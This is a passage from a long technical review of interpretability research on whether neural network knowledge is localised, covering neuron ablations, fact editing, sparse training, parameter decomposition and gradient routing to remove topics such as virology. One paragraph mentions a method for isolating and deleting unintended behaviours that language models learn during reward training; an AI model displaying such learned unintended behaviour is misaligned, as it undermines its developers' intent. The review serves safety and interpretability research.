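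The drops were also larger because the ablation fed the model misleading values. When Han and colleagues instead set the top 0.1% of neurons in the same model to their average activations, formal reasoning lost 8.0 points rather than 32.9, and physical reasoning lost 1.8 rather than 14.9. Other domains lost about 0.6. The damage was still selective, but the model could evidently do most of its formal reasoning without any information from those neurons. Deleting the whole skill would require ablating many more neurons, and the additional ones are more likely to serve other domains too.

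### Why do other studies find mixed neurons?

Saha and colleagues could barely separate grammar from meaning by sorting a language model's neurons, although they could do so with a change of coordinates. This seems to contradict the result for the four domains, but the two studies differ in several ways:

- Saha and colleagues used language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-2 control suggests that a model must be able to reason before it has separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning.
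- Grammar and meaning both fall within Han and colleagues' language domain, which includes a task about word meanings (completing "sapphires, and other" with "gems"). Brain imaging hasn't reliably separated grammar from meaning within the human language network either, as Saha and colleagues point out.
- Saha and colleagues averaged a layer's output over all the words in a sentence and checked which sentences ended up close together. Han and colleagues looked at neurons inside the layers and estimated their effect on one answer.
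- Saha and colleagues sorted the axes of the residual stream, which have no special role, so specialisation is less likely there than in the neurons inside the layers.
- Saha and colleagues divided up the whole layer, whereas Han and colleagues compared only the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

Both results can therefore be true. A large model can have specialised neurons for broad kinds of task and still mix finer distinctions across all the axes of its residual stream.

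A third study found even less sharing within a domain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models, where a circuit is the set of parts that is enough to perform a task. The circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped little with each other or with those for tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts. Even so, how well one task's circuit could perform another task depended on whether the tasks were of the same kind. A small overlap between two circuits may therefore include the parts that matter most.

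Specialised neurons also coexist with general ones. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference. If the same neurons handle two skills, using both at once can mix up the signals, and training on one can damage the other. In brains, specialisation might also save energy, because fewer neurons need to be active at a time. But a language model's training doesn't penalise active neurons, so saving energy can't fully explain specialisation. The interference explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models during training rather than experimenting on finished ones.

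### The search for facts

Researchers had already tried to locate single facts, which are much smaller than domains. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the idea to Geva and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a transformer's MLP layers work like a memory. A neuron in these layers detects a pattern in the input and makes certain next words more likely. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that some of these "knowledge neurons" store facts, such as that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. They tested this by turning the neurons up and down and checking whether the model became more or less likely to express the fact.

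Later results suggest that many of these neurons do something more general, and that a neuron can matter a lot for one fact because it matters for almost everything. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), copying the activations of the top 20 knowledge neurons from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another didn't transfer the capital in any of five attempts. On average, about seven of the top 20 neurons for a fact belonged to a group of 27 "routing" neurons that recurred across very different facts, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

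Also in 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, the method behind the Eiffel Tower experiment described earlier. On average, restoring the original activations in early and middle MLP layers did the most to bring back the correct answer, so they edited the weights in those layers to change facts. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

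Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, the same model, and then tried to edit each one in several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. But in most layers the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero, and in the layer that Meng and colleagues' method normally edits it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

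These percentages make the failure look a little worse than it was, because the edits achieved on average at least 96% of the largest possible change in every layer tested except the last, which left very little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. There, the layer explained much less of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

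An edit can work even in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because the residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs. Suppose a middle layer adds 2 to the score for "Paris" whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, and we edit a later layer to add 5 to the score for "Rome" on the same prompts. The model now answers "Rome", although the weights that favour "Paris" haven't changed. Hase and colleagues suggest that edits override facts in roughly this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

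### Better evidence about location

Later work has made successful edits look weaker still as evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined a claim that 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, control whether the model answers truthfully. A simple edit to those heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads often did nothing. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit in each place, random heads worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone worked as well as retraining the whole model, so a successful edit to one head doesn't show that truthfulness is located only there.

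Tracing also points to different layers for different wordings of the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it pointed to layer 12 for the prompt "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", layer 16 for a prompt describing the tower as "in the middle of" a city, and layer 20 for one calling it "the most iconic structure in" a city. The average pattern is more stable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports two sites in all four models it covers, an early one at the last word of the subject and a late one at the answer.

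How well a change lasts depends on where it is made. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed facts about which sport an athlete plays. They located the facts by finding the layers where the sport first becomes easy to decode from the athlete's name. Edits there held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on some of the original facts. Edits guided by output tracing were often no better than updating the whole model. Guo and colleagues think output tracing tends to pick out the parts that turn a fact into an answer, so the fact remains available by another route.

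In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) confined invented people's personal details to randomly chosen weights during training, so they could check whether methods for removing knowledge changed the right weights. The best existing method suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method given the locations of the weights that held them. But its changes were barely better targeted than chance, scoring 0.515 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method given the locations scored 0.915. When the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, more of the suppressed addresses came back after the existing method than after the one given the locations. So a model can stop producing a fact even though most of the weights that store it are intact.

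*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares different models using the same data and removal methods. The less entangled models lost less of their other knowledge for a given amount of forgetting.

The clearest recent success is in finding neurons for individual people and places, rather than for facts about them. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity. They found one for Barack Obama in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. When they multiplied its activation by −3, a score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Tests of this kind showed a selective effect for 131 of 200 entities. The Obama neuron also usually responded to misspellings of his name, and the neuron for Paris responded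 to the city's name in other languages.

A single neuron could stand in for a name. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the named entity's neuron at that position. The correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63% of the questions it could answer with the real name, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron.

These neurons are probably more like index entries than stores of facts, since one neuron gives access to many facts that later layers supply. Related entities can also share a neuron. One neuron ranked first for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another ranked first for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Other reasons for caution are that reversing the sign of an activation is more drastic than removing it, that the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity, and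 that the effects were weaker in other families of models.

Causal importance is therefore a poor guide to where a network stores a fact. Tracing shows where information passes on its way to an answer, and a successful edit shows where new information can override the original. To show that certain weights store a fact, researchers would have to delete those weights and check that neither rephrased questions nor a little retraining brings the fact back.

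The same caution applies to the four domains because attribution patching is closely related to causal tracing. Han and colleagues identified neurons that the answers depend on, not the place where a model stores grammar or arithmetic. Their ablations still show that these abilities can be disrupted separately, at least in part.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Training can also encourage separate parts without specifying what they should be. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI to predict computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survived. Each neuron then has very few connections, so the model can't easily spread a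 concept over many neurons. The researchers didn't tell it which concepts to separate. (Other methods do assign chosen concepts to chosen parameters, as a later section explains.)

To measure how compact the resulting mechanisms were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else in the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Deleting the few neurons and channels in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

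One circuit determines whether a piece of text in a program ends with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value sets the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections.

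Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar mechanism.

The sparsity also made single weights easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role of their own, which is not true of ordinary models.

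Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect this kind of training ever to match the efficiency of ordinary training, which rules it out for the most capable models.

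Sparse weights don't remove all mixing either. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. In more complex tasks, concepts still spread across several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might solve this, but also that a small amount of superposition may be the better way to compute.

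## Can the weights of a trained network be divided into separate mechanisms?

Gao and colleagues had to train special models to get weights that are easier to interpret. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for dividing an ordinary trained network without altering it. These methods write the full set of weights as a sum and treat each term as a candidate for a separate mechanism, rather than sorting the weights into groups.

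### Two mechanisms in one matrix

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with the weights

W = [4, −2; 1, 3],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Nothing about these four numbers suggests a division, but W is the sum of

A = [1, 1; 2, 2]

B = [3, −3; −1, 1].

Suppose a layer's two-by-two weight matrix is the sum of two matrices, A and B, each of which implements one mechanism. A adds the two inputs and outputs the total times (1, 2). B subtracts the second input from the first and outputs the difference times (3, −1). On the input (1, 1), A outputs (2, 4) and B outputs zero, so we can delete all or part of B without changing the result. On the input (1, −1), B outputs (6, −2) and A outputs zero. Both mechanisms contribute to all four weights, so setting any one weight to zero would damage both, but we can remove either mechanism without affecting the other by subtracting its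 matrix.

Each of these matrices reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, so that every entry is a product of an entry of u and an entry of v. Such a matrix has rank one and is written uvᵀ. Parameter decomposition looks for a sum

W ≈ Σ uvᵀ

for each weight matrix in the network. The sum may have more terms than W has rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

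There are infinitely many such sums. W is also the sum of C = [4, 0; 1, 0] and D = [0, −2; 0, 3], which gives each input neuron its own term. But on the input (1, 1), C outputs (4, 1) and D outputs (−2, 3), and we need both to get (2, 4). We also need both for the input (1, −1). A and B are the better division for a network that receives these two inputs, because we need only one of them for each input. The right division depends on the data as well as the weights, so if the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), C and D would be better.

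### Four requirements

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of these methods in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Their example of a mechanism is the stored fact that the sky is blue. A network might spread this fact over many neurons in several layers, but they expect a single vector in parameter space to implement it. Changing the weights along that vector should alter the output when the network uses the fact, and deleting the vector should have no effect when it doesn't. Such a vector would be close to the hidden discrete code that critics of the 1990 argument were challenged to find, though they used the blue sky only as an illustration and did not locate a vector for it.

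In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues list four requirements for a good decomposition:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- Any one input needs as few components as possible.
- Every set of components that includes the needed ones gives the same output, whichever others it includes.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the last requirement, we could call the whole network one component. The third requirement is less obvious, and they explain it with a fake decomposition. For each text in the training data, we make up a component that reproduces the network's output on that text, then add one leftover component to make the sum correct. This meets the first two requirements perfectly, but it is a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails the third requirement because switching on the component for a second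 text would spoil the output for the first.

### From gradients to random ablations

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, introduced by Braun and colleagues in 2025, starts with a set of vectors, each as long as the network's full list of weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each vector contributes to the output. It then trains the k vectors with the highest estimates to reproduce the original output without the others. Training also pushes the vectors to add up to the original weights and to have low rank. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one whose mechanisms spanned several layers.

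The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were absent.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They replaced the full-length vectors with rank-one matrices, which are much cheaper. A matrix of 3,072 by 768 has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one component of it takes only 3,840 numbers. (They call these pieces "subcomponents", since a mechanism may consist of several. "Component" will do here.)

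They also replaced k and the gradients with a second network, which predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. The training program then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays at full strength. One with an importance of 0 ends up at any strength from 0 to 1. The network must give its original output with these altered weights, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero. The importance of a component should therefore stay high only where the network needs it. This method recovered the mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that had defeated its predecessor.

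### Why the worst combination matters

The third requirement must hold in every case, but random ablations test only the average one. Suppose the second network marks 100 components as unneeded, and half of them add 0.1 to some output while the other half subtract 0.1, so that together they cancel. If we delete each one with a probability of one half, the typical error is about 0.5. Deleting all the negative ones and keeping the positive ones gives an error of 5, but random sampling would almost never find that combination.

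The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for such combinations. At each training step, an optimiser adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unneeded components to do as much damage as possible, and the decomposition has to withstand that damage. Bushnaq and colleagues also kept the random ablations because they help early in training. They added a penalty that is slightly higher for one component active on half of all inputs than for two components each active on a quarter. This discourages components that merge two unrelated mechanisms, though some of the finished components still seemed to perform two functions, depending on whether their reading was positive or negative.

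The tests give very different results. Given "The princess lost", their language model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". They searched for the smallest set of components that could produce this prediction with everything else deleted, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, and when the others are partly deleted at random, it is 0.969. But under adversarial ablation, it falls below 0.0005. Even a set of 150 components, selected to withstand adversarial ablation, only kept the probability at 0.443 under that test.

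The six components are sufficient in one setting, where everything else has been removed. Many of the other 144 probably suppress competing predictions, which matters only when the components that produce those predictions are present. Bushnaq and colleagues think that most published methods for finding circuits have the same weakness.

An unlimited adversary would be too strict a test, however. When features are in superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little random interference, which mostly cancels. An adversary could remove only the interference with a negative sign, as in the example with 100 components, and so make a good decomposition fail. The researchers therefore made the adversary in their evaluations use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so that it had to find systematic faults. They don't know how robust a decomposition should be.

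### A decomposed language model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 28 million of these are in the 24 matrices they decomposed, and the rest represent the vocabulary. The decomposition had room for 38,912 components but used 9,972. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero on any one token.

To check the result, they measured the model's loss, a score for its errors in predicting the next token, with different components present. They also report how much of the original training it took the model to reach the same loss:

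| Components present | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column looks worse than the middle one because the final small improvements in a model's loss take most of its training. Still, a model that keeps only its "needed" components is noticeably worse than the original.

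The results under adversarial ablation are weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the original and altered models, which is zero when they are identical. It was 0.83 when the adversary had 20 steps to search, 3.8 with 80 steps and 40 with 320. Some components that the method classifies as unneeded are therefore essential in combination. Shi and colleagues likewise judge that the decomposition only partly meets the third requirement.

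For comparison, the researchers trained transcoders, which replace a layer's calculation with a sparse one, on the same model. When each method was trained in its usual way, the parameter components gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts. When the transcoders were also trained to match the model's final output, the best of them raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the components. But these transcoders were partly fitted to their training conditions. Some had been trained only on the original model's activations, and these raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received each other's slightly inaccurate outputs instead. The components raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

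The researchers tested how easy the components were to interpret by giving a language model several texts on which a component was active, along with one "intruder", and asking it to pick out the intruder. The components did about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. One component was active on the word "it", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

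The components also showed little of the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. When the researchers varied the number of components available from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). The number of transcoder items in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. Of the items in a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for the components.

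The third requirement explains this. Suppose a decomposition replaced one mechanism with two copies, one for English text and one for computer code. On English text, the second copy would count as unneeded, so the training program would sometimes switch it on, making the mechanism's output up to twice as large as it should be. Training a sparse autoencoder involves no such test, because it never switches inactive items back on.

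### Mechanisms that span attention heads

Attention heads look like natural modules because the architecture already separates them. Each head calculates a query at the current word and a key at every earlier word, and takes most of its information from wherever the two match best. In many language models, one head mostly attends to the previous word. The second layer of this model had such a head, but several other heads in the layer also attended to the previous word, though less strongly.

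Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query component and one key component, both active on more than 96% of tokens and spread over several heads. Deleting the query component greatly reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them, while deleting any other query component in the layer had no visible effect. In this case, the heads correspond poorly to the mechanisms, as the neuron axes did in the two-neuron layer.

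Another query component responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but deleting it makes no difference for most of them. It matters mainly when the verb follows a word such as "it" or "there", as in "there is", because its effect depends on a match with a key component for one of those words. As with selective neurons, a strong response doesn't mean that the network needs the component. The detection is also crude, and the model sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

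### Rewriting one component by hand

If a component is a separate mechanism, an engineer should be able to change what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues found six components in one matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons in ordinary text. They kept the read direction of one of these components and replaced its write direction with the one that makes the model predict the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

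The researchers compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that uses examples to train a small low-rank change to a matrix. The LoRA training rewarded the surprised faces and penalised other changes to the predictions. With only ten examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects on both. The edit shows that a component can be rewritten predictably, but the researchers admit that they chose emoticons because the model had a few components devoted to them.

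### Removing a memorised phrase

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) provides a stronger test of separateness. Its method decomposes only the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of inputs and puts everything else into one large component. The adversary may weaken or delete this component on the chosen inputs, but it stays fully active on other text.

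Researchers used a weight decomposition method to study two common phrases in Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", in a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary. The decomposition produced 248 components. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Deleting the components specific to either completion suppressed it, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When the researchers left out the ordinary text and the catch-all component, the method still reproduced both phrases, but deleting any of its components badly damaged the model's predictions on other text.

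They also selected two pairs of components and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", including in natural code. On most other tokens the KL divergence was below 0.1, even where the model was predicting "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. This result is more persuasive than the deletion because the decomposition's training did not reward it, and the researchers tried no other pairs.

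In the 1990 argument, Henry forgot only where his keys were. These models similarly lost one association and kept a very similar one, although both depend partly on the same components. But the association is a short, fixed string of text, which Vigouroux and Sharkey call a relatively easy target, and it is very different from a belief about the world. They also don't report whether a little retraining would bring the phrases back, which was a weakness of many edits in the previous section.

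A broader skill was harder to separate. In the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for everything that the model uses to predict CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 components, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made of these components alone predicted CSS fairly well (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but failed on other languages (2 or more). The researchers couldn't remove just the CSS ability by deleting all 1,638, because the model also uses many of them for other kinds of text. When they deleted only the specialised ones, such as a component for indentation in CSS but not in Python, the model got worse at CSS and kept its other abilities unchanged. This model therefore uses both specialised and shared mechanisms to predict CSS.

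The decomposition may also have missed some mechanisms. If a model has two mechanisms for the same job, the penalty on importance encourages the method to keep one and treat the other as unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with deliberate duplicates, and the decomposition missed many of them. They found no sign of this problem for the two phrases but some evidence of it for CSS.

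### Do these methods work on larger models?

Even the 12-layer model is tiny by current standards, and one obstacle to fully decomposing larger models is the compute required. The network that predicts importances for the four-layer model has eight layers and, going by its published dimensions, about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the four-layer model itself. Finding suitable settings for the penalties and learning rates also takes a lot of trial and error.

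*Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the post that announced the work, nevertheless describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A reply in the comments concedes that, in principle, the method would struggle to separate several mechanisms in the same layer if all of them were active on every token. Both the penalty and the ablations rely on mechanisms being inactive some of the time.

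Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) report less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20, adversarial decomposition scored 0.37 on a small GPT-2 model but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. They also deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature of the activations and measured how much that feature changed compared with the others. The adversarial components were no more selective than random ones, scoring 0.5 times as high on Gemma and 0.9 times as high on Qwen.

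Their own method did better. It learns features of the activations and weight components together, so that each component is active exactly when its feature is. It also trains the components to reproduce the matrix's output, a more direct signal than the output of the whole model many layers later. It scored 0.62 and 0.57 in the intruder test, and its deletions were 2.7 and 6.7 times as selective as random ones. The absolute effect was still small. On Qwen, the chosen feature changed only about 5% as much as the other features did.

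Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so they may not have found the best settings for it. Their result still casts doubt on whether adversarial decomposition is ready for large models. But their own method doesn't settle whether weights can be divided into separate mechanisms either, because it omits the training terms that make components withstand each other's removal. Its components are easier to recognise and edit, but it tests less strictly whether they are separate.

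### Is there one true set of mechanisms?

All these methods assume that a network's mechanisms add together in its weights. Shi and colleagues note that Olah, Turner and Conerly's study of interference weights casts doubt on this assumption. Even if it holds, there may be more than one way to divide the weights into such a sum.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition from different random starts and matched each component with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average match was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81 for the kind that replaces one layer at a time. The researchers doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition and think there may be a range of equally good ones. They add that the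 idea of a single correct decomposition assumes that real networks have "ground truth" mechanisms.

Some disagreement between runs is harmless. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional signal, such as the position on a circle that represents the day of the week. Its matrix, [1, 0; 0, 1], is the sum of [1, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 1], but also of [½, ½; ½, ½] and [½, −½; −½, ½], and of countless other pairs. Two runs could find different pairs and still agree about the mechanism, since an engineer would delete the whole pair.

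If this were the main reason for the mismatch, grouping the components into larger mechanisms should make the results of different runs match. When Bushnaq and colleagues grouped components that tended to be active together, the average match rose only from 0.28 for single rank-one matrices to 0.32. They hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so a better one might raise the match further. So far, there is good evidence that particular pieces of a small network's weights can be removed separately, but not that the full list of pieces is a property of the network rather than of one run of the method.

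## Can training confine a concept to chosen parameters?

Parameter decomposition is used to look for separate mechanisms in a network after training. An engineer who knows in advance which concept should be separate can instead control which weights learn from which examples during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for this. If it works, nobody has to trace where the concept is. The engineer deletes the chosen weights and tests whether the rest of the network retains any of the concept.

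### Masking the gradient

Ordinary training shifts every weight a little in response to every example. Gradient routing first multiplies each example's gradient by a mask. In its simplest form, the update is

θ ← θ − η Σ mᵢ ⊙ ∇Lᵢ

Here θ is the list of weights, η is the step size, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i. The mask mᵢ has one entry per weight, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Example i updates a weight as usual if the weight's mask entry is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the entry is 0. The masks don't change how the network computes its output, so weights that example i doesn't update still contribute to the prediction for that example.

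Suppose a network has two one-weight blocks, u for general use and v reserved for virology. On any virology text, the network outputs u + v, and the correct output is 1. The loss is ½(1 − u − v)², so the gradient for each weight is −(1 − u − v). Both weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.5.

An ordinary training step raises both weights, u and v, to 0.5. The output is now correct, but deleting v would remove only half of what the network has learned. With the mask (0, 1), the same step leaves u at zero and raises v to 0.5, and a second step raises v to 0.75. Everything the network has learned about virology is then in v.

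### Dividing a code in two

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They wanted the first 16 numbers to represent the digits 0 to 4 and the other 16 to represent 5 to 9, so they let each picture's gradient pass only through the half meant for its digit. They also penalised the total activation of the 32 numbers, which encouraged each half to specialise.

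To check the result, they trained new decoders that each received only one half of the code and couldn't change it. The decoder trained on the second half could reconstruct the digits 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same picture for every 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The result hardly varied over 20 runs.

Ordinary training doesn't separate the digits like this. When Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on the digits 0 to 4, its code also worked well for 5 to 9. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda for gradient routing, uses this result as its example of entanglement. It treats entanglement as a property of a set of capabilities together with a learning algorithm, so two capabilities may be entangled under one algorithm and separable under another.

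In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter language model and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. They could then make the model write about California by adding one number to that dimension. The words most aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had confined only "California" to it.

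The model might have had a California direction even without the mask, and since the residual stream has no preferred axes, the mask might only have rotated that direction onto an axis. *Selective modularity* lists as an open question when routing changes a network's structure and when it only selects one of several equivalent versions. The digits are harder to explain as a rotation, because a code for some digits normally works for the others too.

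### Expand, route, ablate

A more demanding test is to remove a topic from a language model. Cloud and colleagues tried this with a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of simple children's stories. They targeted the 20% of stories that mentioned a forest, a tree or a woodland. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the model from scratch, while slowing or reversing the original neurons' learning on selected words in the target stories. They then deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

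They compared this with data filtering, or leaving the target stories out of training. Filtering is usually the standard to beat, since a model can't retain text it wasn't trained on. They also tested RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's internal representations of the unwanted text.

When every target story had a label, RMU worsened the model's predictions on those stories the most, but a little retraining undid most of the damage. Filtering was the most resistant to retraining. When some target stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict target stories than filtering did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this damage grew as the researchers routed more text.

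The side effects were worse in a 700-million-parameter model. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion wasn't selective at first. After some repair training on web text and a little retraining on virology, both increases were small, but the virology increase was almost six times as large as the other. It was nearly as large when the researchers left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, which suggests that the neurons had encoded more than those words.

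### Absorption

Gradient routing can beat filtering when labels are missing, which is surprising because both methods miss the same stories and let the whole network learn from them. Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect they call absorption, which is unrelated to feature absorption in sparse autoencoders. Labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved part of the network. These features then help predict unlabelled text on the same topic, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

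In the example with two weights, u is 0 and v is 0.75 after two labelled texts. A virology text then arrives without a label, so both weights may learn from it. The error is only 0.25, so each weight rises by 0.125. The output is now 1, and it falls to 0.125 if we delete v. A filtered network would have skipped the two labelled texts. Its error on the unlabelled text would have been 1, which would have raised u to 0.5.

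Absorption works only if the reserved part is active on the unlabelled text. If we had switched v off for that example, the error would again have been 1, and u would have risen to 0.5. DEMix, an earlier method, gives each kind of text its own module and runs only one at a time. This is probably why, in the story experiment, it removed the topic only when every target story had a label. *Selective modularity* warns that any design that gates its modules, meaning it can turn them down or off during training, faces the same trade-off.

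Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect with behaviours. They trained an agent to walk around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost, with a separate module for each destination. The training program only sometimes received a label for which of the two the agent had reached. When 5% of the squares were labelled, the diamond module alone did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labelled squares.

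*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models that learn from rewards. It adds two small sets of weights to a model, one to keep and one to delete. When the training program detects unintended behaviour in a response, it lets only the second set learn from that response. It also doubles that set's gradient to keep the overall pressure to learn the same.

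### Reserving heads and neurons

Cloud and colleagues applied their masks mostly to activations, which has two drawbacks. Blocking the gradient at a neuron also stops it from reaching earlier layers through that neuron, so updates to the weights there ignore part of their effect. The weights that carry the neuron's output onward are still updated on the training example, so they learn some of the unwanted topic.

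Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fixed both problems with a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It calculates every gradient in full and then discards the ones for weights that shouldn't learn from the example. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 MLP neurons for the target topic. The training program treats three kinds of text differently:

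- On text with a label for the target topic, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn.
- On text that is clearly about something else, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- On all remaining text, training is normal.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories to imitate an imperfect classifier. At every error rate above zero, masking removed more Spanish than filtering or the original form of gradient routing, but it also weakened the model's English. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model's English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of its training.

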